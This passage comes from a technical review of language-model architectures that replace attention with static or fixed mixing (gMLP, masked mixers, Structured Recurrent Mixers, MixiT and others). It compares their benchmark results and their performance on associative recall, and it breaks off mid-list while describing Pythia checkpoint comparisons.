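### A larger model or a small attention head

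Enlarging gMLP narrows its gap with the transformer on SQuAD v2.0 to 2.7 points at large size. A version with 941 million parameters passes the large transformer, scoring 82.1 against 81.0, but it has 2.8 times as many parameters and uses 3.2 times as much computation. On SQuAD v1.1, this version is still 1.1 points behind the large transformer, even though its perplexity is far better.

This result shows that a big enough network with constant mixing weights can do most of what a transformer does on such tasks. It doesn't show that the two designs are equally good, because Liu, Dai and colleagues did not train a transformer with 941 million parameters. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and present it as proof that MLP-like models can be competitive on a difficult language task.

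The other remedy is to put a little attention back. In the hybrid model, aMLP, each block has one attention head that reads the block's input and adds its output to the gate. At base size the head is 64 channels wide, while the transformer's 12 heads have a combined width of 768 in each layer. Each aMLP head adds about 200,000 weights, or about 7 million over 36 blocks.

The base-sized aMLP scores 80.9 on SQuAD v2.0, which is 10.8 points more than gMLP and 2.3 more than the transformer. At large size it scores 85.4, which is 3.3 points more than the 941-million-parameter gMLP. It does this with about a third of the parameters and computation, so adding a small amount of attention is much more efficient than enlarging the network.

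Liu, Dai and colleagues call this attention "tiny", referring to its size in a single block. aMLP has more blocks than the transformer has layers, so the relative difference is smaller over the whole network. At base size, aMLP's attention heads have a combined width of 2,304 across all blocks, a quarter of the transformer's 9,216. At large size, the proportion is three eighths. These models can do without most of a transformer's attention capacity, but they still compute some mixing weights from the input in every block.

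Several details support the idea that the added heads align sentences. Attention maps from aMLP on MNLI examples mainly link words in one sentence with words in the other. The heads don't improve accuracy on the single sentences of SST-2, where the base-sized aMLP scores 93.4 and gMLP scores 94.2. Better pretraining alone doesn't seem to explain the gain on sentence pairs, although aMLP also has a lower perplexity than gMLP. When Liu, Dai and colleagues plotted MNLI accuracy against perplexity for models of various sizes, gMLP was less accurate than the transformer at the same perplexity, and adding the attention head closed the gap.

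### Does this make attention unnecessary?

Liu, Dai and colleagues conclude that self-attention "is not a necessary ingredient for scaling up machine learning models", though it can be a useful addition. Their evidence from ImageNet is strong, since gMLP matches DeiT at similar size and computation. Their evidence from masked-word prediction is nearly as strong when models are compared by parameter count, but the large gMLP uses 26 percent more computation than the large transformer to reach about the same perplexity.

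For sentence pairs and question answering, the gMLP results support the weaker claim that attention is unnecessary if a much larger network is acceptable, but very useful otherwise. "Pay Attention to MLPs" also claims that a larger gMLP can always offset the difference. This extrapolates from a few model sizes, the largest of which still trailed on SQuAD v1.1.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, give reason to doubt such extrapolation. They pretrained and fine-tuned more than 100 language models spanning ten or more architectures, and found that the standard transformer improved most consistently with scale. MLP-Mixer was among those that were hard to scale, especially on fine-tuned tasks. This result does not directly contradict the gMLP findings, because they did not test gMLP and their Mixer replaced attention only in the part of the network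 that reads the input.

More parameters did not help another of their architectures, which used lightweight convolutions. These mix nearby positions with weights that stay the same for every text. Growing the model from 741 million to 2.3 billion parameters left its pretraining perplexity almost unchanged and lowered its average on GLUE, a set of language tasks including SST-2 and MNLI, from 76.8 to 73.3. The transformer improved from 86.4 to 87.8 over a similar range. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutions struggle when one network has to compare two texts within a single input, which is close to the explanation Liu, Dai and colleagues give for gMLP. Unlike these local convolutions, though, gMLP mixes information across all positions.

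### Text encoders in 2026

Recent attention-free encoders usually restore some input-dependent mixing. *Avey-B* (Acharya and Hammoud, 2026) describes a model that divides a text into pieces and retrieves the most relevant earlier pieces for each one. The model then alternates static layers with dynamic layers. The dynamic layers make the mixing depend on the input by weighting tokens according to how similar their vectors are, without using attention's queries and keys.

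Acharya and Hammoud also trained versions with only one kind of layer, which are useful to compare with gMLP. Each version had 165 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Layers | SST-2 | MNLI | SQuAD v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All static | 91.5 | 77.6 | 54.7 |
| Alternating static and dynamic | 91.9 | 81.4 | 60.7 |
| All dynamic | 87.3 | 68.0 | 50.4 |

As in the 2021 results, dynamic layers make little difference on single sentences and a larger difference on sentence pairs and questions. Dynamic layers alone are not enough, at least in this simple form. The all-static version still retrieves pieces of text by comparing their tokens, so it is not purely static.

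The size of the 3.8-point MNLI difference is uncertain because each score is the best of five runs, and other settings changed MNLI accuracy by much more. In one series of tests, retrieving seven pieces of text instead of five lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 67.2 percent, and retrieving nine brought it back to 80.6. The pattern across tasks therefore deserves more weight than the size of this difference.

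The full Avey-B model, trained on 180 billion tokens, shows a similar pattern. At base size it scores 92.9 on SST-2, slightly above the 92.3 of ModernBERT, a recent transformer of similar size. It scores lower than ModernBERT on MNLI (83.6 against 86.7) and SQuAD v2.0 (68.9 against 77.4), but does better at labeling individual words and retrieving documents. ModernBERT was trained on about 11 times as many tokens, so its lead on MNLI and SQuAD v2.0 may come partly from more training.

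In *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling*, Mokhtari, Haddadi and Rezaii (2026) made a smaller comparison between their own model and transformers of about the same size that they trained for the same number of training steps. Their model mixes positions with autoencoders, networks that squeeze their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. It then refines its estimate of each hidden word in six steps.

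| Task | Input | Autoencoder model, 32 million parameters | Transformer, 28 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | One sentence | 25.9 | 21.9 |
| SST-2 | One sentence | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| MNLI | Two sentences | 53.2 | 63.7 |
| MRPC (do the sentences mean the same?) | Two sentences | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | Question and sentence | 74.0 | 80.8 |

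CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies. The autoencoder model needs 1.9 times less computation than the transformer, but its perplexity is higher, at 27.4 compared with 20.9. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that their results don't support replacing attention completely.

The split between single sentences and pairs is the same as gMLP's, but the fine-tuned version does not use purely static mixing, because one step weights parts of the text by their similarity to the hidden word. The transformer also has only two layers and scores more than 20 points below gMLP's 2021 baseline on MNLI. The study is therefore better evidence that the weakness on sentence pairs persists than of how much static mixing lowers scores in a well-trained model.

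## Models trained without attention to predict the next token

Most large language models learn to predict the next token, which is harder with static mixing than filling in masked words. One reason is that the causal mask stops information from a later query from flowing back to the earlier positions that might hold its answer.

The context also grows with each token, so the model has to predict the second token from one token and the 500th from 499. A static layer has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn useful weights for every length.

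During training, a next-token model also makes predictions at nearly every position at once, whereas BERT predicts only about 15 percent of the tokens in a text. The vector at each position therefore has to support the prediction made there and carry information for predictions at later positions.

### The masked mixer

Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, adapted MLP-Mixer to this task and revised the work in 2025. Without normalization and biases, each layer computes

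U = X + W X

Y = U + α(U V1) V2

where W is an N × N matrix with zeros above the diagonal. If the third row of W begins 0.5, −1, 2, position 3 receives 0.5x_1 − x_2 + 2x_3, whatever the text is. With 512 positions, W has 131,328 adjustable weights, about an eighth as many as a standard attention layer with 512 channels.

Badger found that a single matrix trained better than MLP-Mixer's two-matrix version. This is partly because the mask leaves some of the two-matrix version's hidden units unused if there are more hidden units than positions.

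Badger also put the masked mixer's static weights through a softmax, as the transformer with distance-only attention does. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose from 1.72 to 2.15. Static mixing therefore does much worse when it can only average, and the softmax may explain part of that transformer's poor result at predicting masked words.

The masked mixer has a fixed maximum sequence length because the size of W is fixed. Badger's implementation also recomputes the whole window for every token it generates, while a transformer stores and reuses the keys and values of earlier tokens.

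### Comparison with transformers at equal compute

Badger first compared the two designs on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. The result depended on how well the transformer was tuned and on the hardware.

| Training budget | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours on one RTX 3060 | Masked mixer | 1.86 |
| | Llama-style transformer, 32 heads | 1.91 |
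| | Llama-style transformer, 4 heads | 1.71 |
| 2.25 hours on four V100s | Masked mixer | 1.72 |
| | Llama-style transformer, 4 heads | 1.73 |
| | GPT-1, the 2018 transformer design | 1.77 |

The transformer performs worse than the mixer with the default 32 heads but clearly better with four. Its lead disappears on the V100s because those older chips cannot run FlashAttention 2, a faster way of computing attention.

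The main comparison used a 10-billion-token version of FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. Badger trained each model for 200,000 steps, which took about 20 hours on four V100s. The mixers had 1,024 channels and the transformers had 512. According to *Masked Mixers II*, a set of notes on the experiments, models with these widths and 16 layers needed about the same time and memory per step. Each batch held 65,536 tokens at every context length, so a shorter context meant more texts per batch.

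The masked mixer reached a lower loss than the transformer at contexts shorter than 512 tokens, while the transformer had the lower loss at 512 tokens and longer. Badger (2026), in *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation*, gives losses at 512 tokens of 2.573 for the transformer and 2.628 for the mixer, a difference of about 2 percent. These correspond to perplexities of 13.1 and 13.8, a difference of about 6 percent.

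The small gap shows that static mixing can be nearly as good a use of training time as attention at this scale. It does not show that W does the same work as attention, because the mixer is also twice as wide, so its position-wise MLPs are much larger. Badger's models trained on mathematical text show how much this difference in size matters.

| Model | Channels | Layers | Compute relative to the transformer | Loss |
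|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 512 | 16 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Masked mixer | 512 | 16 | About one half | 1.79 |
| Masked mixer | 512 | 32 | About 1 | 1.65 |
| Masked mixer | 1,024 | 16 | About 1 | 1.53 |

At the same width and number of layers, the mixer's perplexity is about 49 percent higher than the transformer's. Doubling the mixer's width closes most of the gap. Badger trained these models with padding on the left, which makes the mixer somewhat less efficient, so the mixer's true disadvantage is probably smaller than the table shows.

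Badger explains the effect of context length through invertibility, which is how well the input can be recovered from the model's internal vectors. On this view, the mixer does best on tasks that require keeping most of the input. Predicting one token from a long text requires only a little of it, so attention's ability to ignore the rest is an advantage. Another explanation, which the comparison can't distinguish from Badger's, is that relations at fixed distances are enough for most predictions in a short context, while a longer context offers more chances to look something up by content.

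Badger also gave the models context from both sides, and the gap between them stayed almost the same. This result does not rule out the causal mask as the difficulty, because each model consisted of a forward half and a backward half, joined only at the end. Within each half, information still moved in one direction, so it could not pass from a query to earlier positions and then back.

The gap fell from 2.0 to 1.8 percent when the models predicted two tokens ahead, and nearly disappeared when they predicted the second half of a 512-token text from the first half alone.

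*Masked Mixers II* also reports that training a transformer without MLPs failed to reduce the loss properly, even with attention in their place. The notes give no figures for this. Huben and Morris proved that attention can do an MLP's work, but their construction needs far more heads than an ordinary attention layer has, and training may not find such an arrangement even with enough heads.

### Recovering the input

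Badger tested how much of a text the models keep by trying to reconstruct it from the last layer's vectors. The procedure feeds random vectors into the model in place of the text, then adjusts them over 500 steps of gradient descent to bring the last layer's vectors as close as possible to those the real text produced. It then converts the adjusted vectors into tokens and counts how many are wrong.

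Untrained masked mixers allowed almost perfect reconstruction, and the larger ones still did after training on TinyStories. Small transformers allowed very little, although training improved them somewhat. With ten times as much training, the difference shrank substantially. On FineWeb-edu, the mixers' reconstructions also became less accurate as the context grew.

A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information is missing, since gradient descent may fail to find the right input. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) therefore uses a stronger method, freezing a model and training a second network to reconstruct the text from the frozen model's last-layer vector at the last position. This is a harder test than the earlier one, which usually used the vectors from every position. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered from 512-token texts.

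| What the model learned to do | Masked mixer, 1,024 channels | Transformer, 512 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Predict the next token | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Reconstruct its input | 77.0 | 33.5 |

After next-token training, hardly more of the text can be recovered from the last vector in either model than in an untrained model. Much larger pretrained transformers do only slightly better at this length, with recovery rates of 5.6 percent for Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters and 5.3 percent for a Llama model with about a billion. The mixer has a large advantage only when trained to reconstruct its input, although its vector is also twice as wide. Static mixing can therefore pack a long text into one vector, but training a model to predict the next token does little to teach it this.

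### Similar loss, different representations

Loss measures only how good a model's predictions are, so two models can have similar losses but represent the text differently. Badger's memory experiments provide some evidence of this. They use models in which an encoder compresses each chunk of text into one vector, and a decoder predicts tokens from those vectors and the tokens of the current chunk.

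In Badger's experiments, a transformer decoder that received vectors from a frozen masked-mixer encoder trained less efficiently than one that received no information about the earlier chunks. Training the encoder together with the decoder did not solve the problem. Badger concludes that the two architectures tend to organize their representations very differently.

Difficulty in training could also explain the result. In another of the experiments, decoders at first gained nothing from frozen vectors that contained nearly the whole text. They learned to use the vectors only after a stage of training in which they had no other source of information. A mixer's vectors might become useful to a transformer after similar training or a suitable conversion.

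Badger's retrieval experiments show more directly that loss can be a poor guide to how useful a model's vectors are. A language model wrote a one-sentence summary of each passage. The mixer or transformer then had to match each summary to its passage by comparing their vectors. Among 32 candidate passages, a mixer with 512 channels chose correctly 81.2 percent of the time and a transformer of the same width 66.2 percent, even though the mixer's next-token loss was much worse (1.79 compared with 1.39).

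With more retrieval training and a mixer twice as wide, the difference between the mixer and the transformer was largest when there were many candidates. Among 8,192 passages, the mixer found the right one 70.6 percent of the time, the transformer 50.4 percent, and E5 Mistral Instruct, a much larger retrieval model, 68.8 percent. Badger trained the mixer and the transformer on summaries like those in the test. E5 Mistral had no such training, so its score is weaker evidence about architecture.

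"Retrieval" here means matching whole documents. To match a summary, a model needs one vector that captures what a passage is about. Associative recall requires finding one particular value in the text, which that vector may not contain. The mixer's success at retrieval is therefore not evidence that static mixing can do associative recall.

### Sparse all-MLP models

Yu, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) built the largest static model in this group, described in *Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP*. They combined gMLP with mixture-of-experts layers to give the model more mixing matrices without increasing the computation for each token.

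Sending tokens to different experts, as transformers do, works badly when the experts mix information between tokens. Each expert can mix only the tokens it receives, so tokens sent to different experts can't exchange information. A dense gMLP had a perplexity of 15.7, which rose to 17.2 with 32 experts and to 20.5 with 64.

Yu, Artetxe and colleagues therefore divided the channels instead. Each expert receives some of the channels at every position and mixes them with its own matrix. However, to choose an expert for a channel, the router would need that channel's values across the whole text, including tokens the model has yet to predict. Their main version fixes the assignment of channels to experts in advance, so the mixing stays static. Another version uses the first 20 percent of the text to choose experts and predicts only the rest, which makes the choice of matrix depend on the input.

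They compared the main version with mixture-of-experts transformers that used about the same computation. At about 3.5 billion parameters, the main version had a perplexity of 13.46, compared with 13.57 for the best of four transformers. They then trained a version with 9.41 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. Its perplexity was lower than the 10.09 of a Switch Transformer with 10.31 billion parameters. The Switch Transformer is the most informative comparison at this size because two of the other transformers were unstable in training.

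Yu, Artetxe and colleagues also tested the models on six tasks without further training. The scores below are percentages.

| Task | Static model, 9.41 billion parameters | Switch Transformer, 9.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| PIQA | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| StoryCloze | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Winogrande | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| HellaSwag | 54.5 | 52.5 |
| ReCoRD | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Average | 68.2 | 67.8 |

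The averages are nearly equal, but the static model scores 6.4 points lower on ReCoRD, where a model reads a news passage and fills a gap in a statement with a name from the passage. The other five tasks mostly test common sense on short inputs. gMLP has a similar weakness on SQuAD, where the answer also has to come from a passage.

### Structured Recurrent Mixers

Badger's 2026 Structured Recurrent Mixers (SRMs) make static mixing faster at generating text. Badger noticed that many mixing matrices in trained masked mixers had nearly constant rows or columns, or weights that shrank with distance. An SRM builds in these patterns by setting the weight from position j to position i to either λ^(i−j) a_j or λ^(i−j) a_i, where λ is a trained decay factor and a is a trained list with one number for each position.

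In the version with a_j, position i receives a running sum:

s_i = λ s_(i−1) + a_i x_i

The model can update this sum at each new token and discard the old vectors, so its memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. The weights still don't depend on the tokens. The best SRMs use several heads and divide them between the two forms.

The following losses are for 16-layer models after about 13 billion tokens of FineWeb-edu, with a context of 512 tokens.

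| Model | Channels | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 512 | 2.573 | 13.1 |
| Masked mixer | 1,024 | 2.628 | 13.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 512 | 2.758 | 15.8 |
| SRM | 1,024 | 2.80 | 16.4 |
| SRM | 512 | 3.002 | 20.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 256 | 3.065 | 21.4 |

Badger concludes that SRMs train more efficiently than Mamba-2, which computes its mixing from the input. This holds for models that train at the same speed, such as the SRM with 1,024 channels and the Mamba-2 with 256, but that SRM has 184 million parameters and that Mamba-2 only 19 million. A Mamba-2 with 512 channels and 69 million parameters has a lower loss than the large SRM, although it trains more slowly. The SRM's static mixing therefore uses the hardware more efficiently here, but needs far more parameters to reach the same loss.

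The SRM's main advantage is its speed in generating text. On one H100 chip, it produced 12 times as many tokens per second as a transformer trained with the same compute, and it could process about 170 times as many texts at once. This speed helps when a program can check the answers. With equal computation on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the SRM could generate many more answers per problem, and it produced a correct one for about 30 percent more problems.

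The SRM does much worse than the transformer at extracting facts from a text. On SWDE, which asks for facts stated in web pages, the transformer scored 21.1, the SRM 3.5 and Mamba-2 2.3. The transformer also beat the SRM by 23.0 to 1.5 on a version of SQuAD in which the model completes the answer. However, the SRM beat the transformer by 16.9 to 5.1 on SQuAD v2, which includes unanswerable questions. Mamba-2's low SWDE score fits the theoretical result that input-dependent weights don't ensure good recall when memory has a fixed size.

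### Weights computed from the current token

Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues (2026), in *CoFrGeNet*, tested replacements for attention in larger models trained on much more data. Their networks use continued fractions, expressions of the form a_0 + 1/(a_1 + 1/(a_2 + …)), in which each a is a linear function of the input.

Dhurandhar and colleagues designed two replacements for attention. One applies continued fractions to each channel along the sequence, mixes the results with two triangular matrices and multiplies the two outputs entry by entry. Its matrices are constant, as in gMLP. The other computes a score for every position from the current token's vector, applies a causal softmax and averages the value vectors with the resulting weights. They report results only for the second, because it often did slightly better.

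In CoFrGeNet, the weight that position i gives to position j depends on the vector at i and on the number j, but not on what position j contains. Because the weight changes with the vector at i, CoFrGeNet's results aren't evidence for static mixing, but they do bear on whether a model needs to compare tokens with one another. A single layer can't search for a matching key, although later layers can use context that earlier layers have added to the vector at i.

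A 1.21-billion-parameter model with only its attention replaced slightly outperformed the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-xl. After training on OpenWebText, it had a perplexity of 18.22 on the WikiText-2 test, compared with 18.30 for GPT2-xl. A special training schedule updated the new model's parameters in stages, and without that schedule its perplexity was 21.82. The schedule therefore had a much larger effect than the 0.08 difference between the two models.

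Dhurandhar and colleagues also trained Llama-style models on 2 trillion tokens. The original, with 3.2 billion parameters, did better on seven of eight tasks than the version without standard attention, which had 2.5 billion. Most of the differences were small, but they reached 4.0 points on HellaSwag and 5.8 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Because the version without standard attention was also smaller, its lower accuracy may not come entirely from how it mixes information between tokens.

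### Static mixing in the largest language models

None of these studies describes a frontier-scale language model that uses only static mixing. The largest static model they describe, by Yu, Artetxe and colleagues, has 9.41 billion parameters and was trained on far less data than the Llama-style models in *CoFrGeNet*. Badger's models have at most hundreds of millions of parameters.

Developers of recent large models have replaced some attention layers with other layers that also compute their mixing from the input. Badger lists Granite 4 and Nemotron 3, which combine Mamba layers with a transformer, and Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, which use another kind of recurrent layer called a gated delta network. All four keep some attention. The companies behind the leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't check how those models mix positions.

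## Small tasks that isolate what mixing must do

The next token in a text may depend on the previous word, the topic of the paragraph or a name from several pages back, and a language model's loss averages over all of these. Researchers therefore also train small models on artificial tasks in which they know exactly which positions a model has to combine. According to *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, scores on one such task, multi-query associative recall, predict much of the gap in language modeling between attention and its more efficient substitutes. The paper also warns that comparing whole architectures mixes up several design choices, since a Mamba-2 layer, for example, combines a recurrence, a gate and a short convolution. Disabling one part of a single architecture at a time is a cleaner method.

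### Freezing parts of a transformer

Dong and colleagues trained a standard small Llama-style transformer and three variants, each with some part frozen at its random starting values.

| Model | What training cannot change | Do the mixing weights depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | Yes |
| Frozen-MLP | The MLPs | Yes |
| Frozen-QK | The query and key matrices | Yes |
| MixiT ("Mixing Transformer") | The whole mixing matrix | No |

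MixiT's mixing matrix is the identity plus small random numbers, adjusted so that each row sums to 1. Each position therefore mostly keeps its own vector and receives a little from the others in random proportions. Training can change the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs, but not those proportions.

### Finding a value by its key

The retrieval task is a form of associative recall. The input is a list of up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and the model must output that key's value. For K 5 M 8 R 2 K, the answer is 5.

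The k-hop task, which Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky defined in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), chains several such lookups. In the sequence a d c a d a, one hop goes from the final a to the token after the previous a, which is d. A second hop goes from that d to the token after the previous d, which is c. Dong and colleagues used sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops, and gave every model five layers.

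| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100 | 97.01 | 100 | 11.24 |
| k-hop | 99.99 | 96.73 | 99.89 | 48.58 |

Picking a random value from the list would answer about 13 percent of the retrieval questions correctly, because some lists are short. MixiT does no better, so it shows no sign of matching the query with its key.

Transformers usually solve such tasks with an induction head, a mechanism that spans two attention layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the two steps. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous one and copies its token, so the 5 in the example also carries the label K. In the second layer, the final K attends to the position labeled K and retrieves the 5. A fixed mixing matrix could do the first step, which uses only position, but the second step has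 to find its source by content.

Dong and colleagues found both steps in a trained Frozen-QK model. This is possible because an attention score depends on the vectors as well as on W_QK. Suppose the random W_QK gives a large weight to the product of the query position's third channel and the other position's seventh. Training cannot change that weight, but it can change what the embeddings and earlier layers put in those two channels.

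*Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) removed even the random matrices by setting all query, key and value matrices to the identity, so that the scores are plain dot products between the positions' vectors. The resulting model did about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer on five kinds of problem that require inferring a rule from examples. Like Frozen-QK, it still compared tokens with one another.

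### Why MixiT fails at recall

Unlike the standard model, MixiT uses mixing weights that are the same for every input and that training cannot adjust. Either property could explain its failure at recall, so the failure doesn't by itself show that learned static mixing would fail.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the first property. They prove that one layer of Frozen-QK attention and an MLP, with enough heads, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs. They argue that MixiT cannot do this because its mixing step is linear in the input. That argument holds for the mixing step alone, but MixiT also has nonlinear MLPs, and the theory section showed that position-wise MLPs can do the selecting when the mixing is fixed.

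Lack of room doesn't explain the failure either. Static mixing under a causal mask has to deliver the whole list to the last position (see the theory section). Each key and each value carries about 7 bits, so 30 pairs amount to about 420 bits, which could fit in MixiT's 1,024-channel vectors. MixiT apparently couldn't learn to pack the list through random weights and then unpack the right item.

### Tasks that random mixing can do

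On several other tasks MixiT matches or beats the standard transformer.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding two numbers modulo 599 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 95.80 | 97.38 | 96.17 |
| Classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |

None of these tasks requires the model to search. Both numbers in the first task have ten digits, so the digits that determine a given digit of the sum, including any carry, are always at the same positions. For brackets, a model can count how many more have opened than closed at each point. In "(()" the counts are 1, 2 and 1, and the brackets don't balance because the last count isn't zero. A fixed matrix that adds up all earlier positions with equal weights produces these counts. For reviews, Dong and colleagues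 suggest that the words together largely reveal the sentiment, whatever their order.

MixiT's mixing weights are random, but the bracket task needs equal ones, and some evidence suggests that this lowers its accuracy. It classified 77.93 percent of the bracket sequences correctly with four heads and 91.83 percent with 256. Each head has its own random matrix, so adding heads gives the MLPs more patterns to use. A model that learned its mixing weights would not need so many random patterns. Adding heads made no difference for the reviews.

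Dong and colleagues also tested how much each model could memorize. They drew 262,144 key-value pairs at random, with 512 possible values, so each pair holds 9 bits that a model can learn only by memorizing. All models had two layers and the same width.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69 | 724,352 | 2.25 |
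| MixiT | 67 | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19 | 394,880 | 1.13 |

The paper's prose swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the accuracies and parameter counts confirm the order above. Freezing the MLPs reduces storage the most, even per trainable parameter, which fits the view that MLPs store most of a transformer's facts. MixiT stores nearly as much as Frozen-QK, so it hardly matters here whether the mixing depends on the input. Training the queries and keys does help, and the standard model's 2.98 is a minimum because the model had already memorized every pair.

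### The same models on text

For language modeling, Dong and colleagues trained the models for 40,000 steps on sequences of 256 tokens. They report log perplexity, and the table adds perplexity.

| Model | WikiText-103: log perplexity | Perplexity | FineWeb-edu: log perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.78 | 16.1 | 3.05 | 21.1 |
| Frozen-QK | 3.07 | 21.5 | 3.16 | 23.6 |
| MixiT | 3.73 | 41.7 | 4.08 | 59.1 |

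Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive. That is fair on FineWeb-edu, where its perplexity is 12 percent higher than the standard model's, but less so on WikiText-103, where it is 34 percent higher. Frozen-QK also processed 24 percent more training samples per second than the standard model, and MixiT 32 percent more, so both would compare somewhat better at equal training time.

MixiT's perplexity is 2.6 times the standard model's on one dataset and 2.8 times on the other. Badger's masked mixer, which learns its static weights, had only 1.49 times the perplexity of a transformer of the same width and depth. The data and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of MixiT's deficit on text comes from its random weights.

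### Static mixing with learned weights

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024), in *Positional Attention*, studied the case that MixiT leaves out, in which training can shape the attention pattern but the pattern is the same for every input. Their positional transformer does this by computing queries and keys from position encodings alone, while the values come from the data as usual. It has no causal mask.

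They tested it on sequences of 30 tokens with at most three hops. The standard transformer reached almost zero loss with as few as three layers. The positional transformer generally did worse and needed more layers to approach the same result. It did poorly at every depth when the test sequences used letters that did not appear in training. Learned static weights are therefore still clearly worse on this task, though less so in deeper models.

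The need for extra layers agrees with the theory. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that a positional transformer can simulate a standard one, but their construction needs about log N times as many layers and about N² positions instead of N. They suggest that the remaining difficulty lies in training, because gradient descent has trouble finding good weights when the task calls for different connections on every input, even though such weights exist.

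On numerical tasks the result was reversed. Both models were trained on numbers between −2 and 2 to compute running sums, minimums and medians, to sort, and to find the largest sum of consecutive entries. When they were tested on larger numbers, the positional transformer's error grew much less. These tasks can be solved with connections that never change. To find the smallest of 7, 3, 5, 9, 2, 6, 8 and 4, a network can compare neighbors in pairs, and a position-wise MLP can keep the smaller of each pair. The first round leaves 3, 5, 2 and 4, the second leaves 3 and 2, and the third leaves 2. The network compares the same pairs of positions whatever the numbers are.

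In one test by Back de Luca and colleagues, the input lists categories with values and ends with an instruction such as "Find min of Cat5, Cat8, Cat11 and Cat20". The model has to match names, which looks like a search by content, yet the positional transformer did better than the standard one on new category names and larger values. Because the instruction always comes at the end and there is no causal mask, the lookup construction from the theory section would work here, but the researchers did not check whether the model had learned it.

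A small experiment in *An Integrable Token Mixing Layer from the Generalized Yang Baxter Equation* (2026) also suggests that learned static mixing can do some recall. An MLP-Mixer with 3,770 parameters reached 83.8 percent accuracy on a recall task, ahead of several linear mixers. It also beat the paper's attention model, but attention losing at recall is so unusual that this result is probably weak evidence about attention in general.

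### One fixed pattern to learn

Baherwani and colleagues instead tested how fast different architectures learn a fixed pattern. In their linear-map task, the model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on a few input bits, three in the basic version. It is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the first output bit depends on input bits 2, 5 and 11, it does so in every example of that training run.

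MLP-Mixer learned this task about ten times faster than a transformer. With 32 input bits, the Mixer still made progress while the transformer and five recurrent designs, including Mamba, stayed at their starting loss.

The hard part is finding the right positions. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 11,440 ways to choose seven, and the transformer did worst when each output depended on about half of the inputs. The loss on one output bit would stay flat for a long time, then fall abruptly just as two attention heads settled on the relevant bits. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned much faster. With eight relevant bits, it converged in under 1,000 steps, whereas without the bonus it had made almost no progress after 10,000.

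A Mixer has a separate adjustable weight for each pair of positions, so it can raise the weight from bit 5 to output 1 directly. A transformer has to compute that weight from the match between two position-dependent vectors, and the matrices that determine this match also determine all the head's other weights. More heads helped the transformer, perhaps because each head gives it another chance to find a pattern. It did worse with more layers, and models with 8 or 12 layers could not solve the task in 10,000 steps.

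The second task uses cellular automata. A state is a row of colored cells, and a lookup table gives each cell's next color from its own current color and those of its two neighbors. If the table maps 2, 0, 1 to 3, then a 0 with a 2 on its left and a 1 on its right becomes a 3. The model receives the rows one after another and predicts the next cell. With rows of eight cells, the three cells that determine the next one are nine, eight and seven places before it.

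Here MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that the Mixer had to learn the pattern separately for every cell. They could test this explanation by training a Mixer with one weight per distance, but they did not do so.

There may be a second reason. In the harder versions of the task, each example uses one of many lookup tables, and the model has to work out which. It could do this by finding an earlier place where the same three colors occurred and checking what followed, which is a search by content. The experiment doesn't separate this difficulty from the first.

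Baherwani and colleagues caution that the patterns in both tasks are positional, and that context-dependent patterns, such as induction heads, may behave differently. The Mixer's advantage therefore shows that attention can be an inefficient way to learn fixed connections, but not that a Mixer could learn the connections that attention makes based on content.

### Attention patterns as a bottleneck in Pythia

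In the same paper, Baherwani and colleagues look for this bottleneck in real language models. They use Pythia, a family of transformers whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from throughout training. The models they use range from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size.

One of their tests gives a model a string of tokens and then repeats it without its last token, which the model must supply. When a model learned to do this, the ability appeared suddenly, at a step that differed from run to run. All ten runs succeeded at the two largest model sizes, but some runs of the smaller models never did.

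To find out what had changed, they compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and recorded each head's attention pattern.
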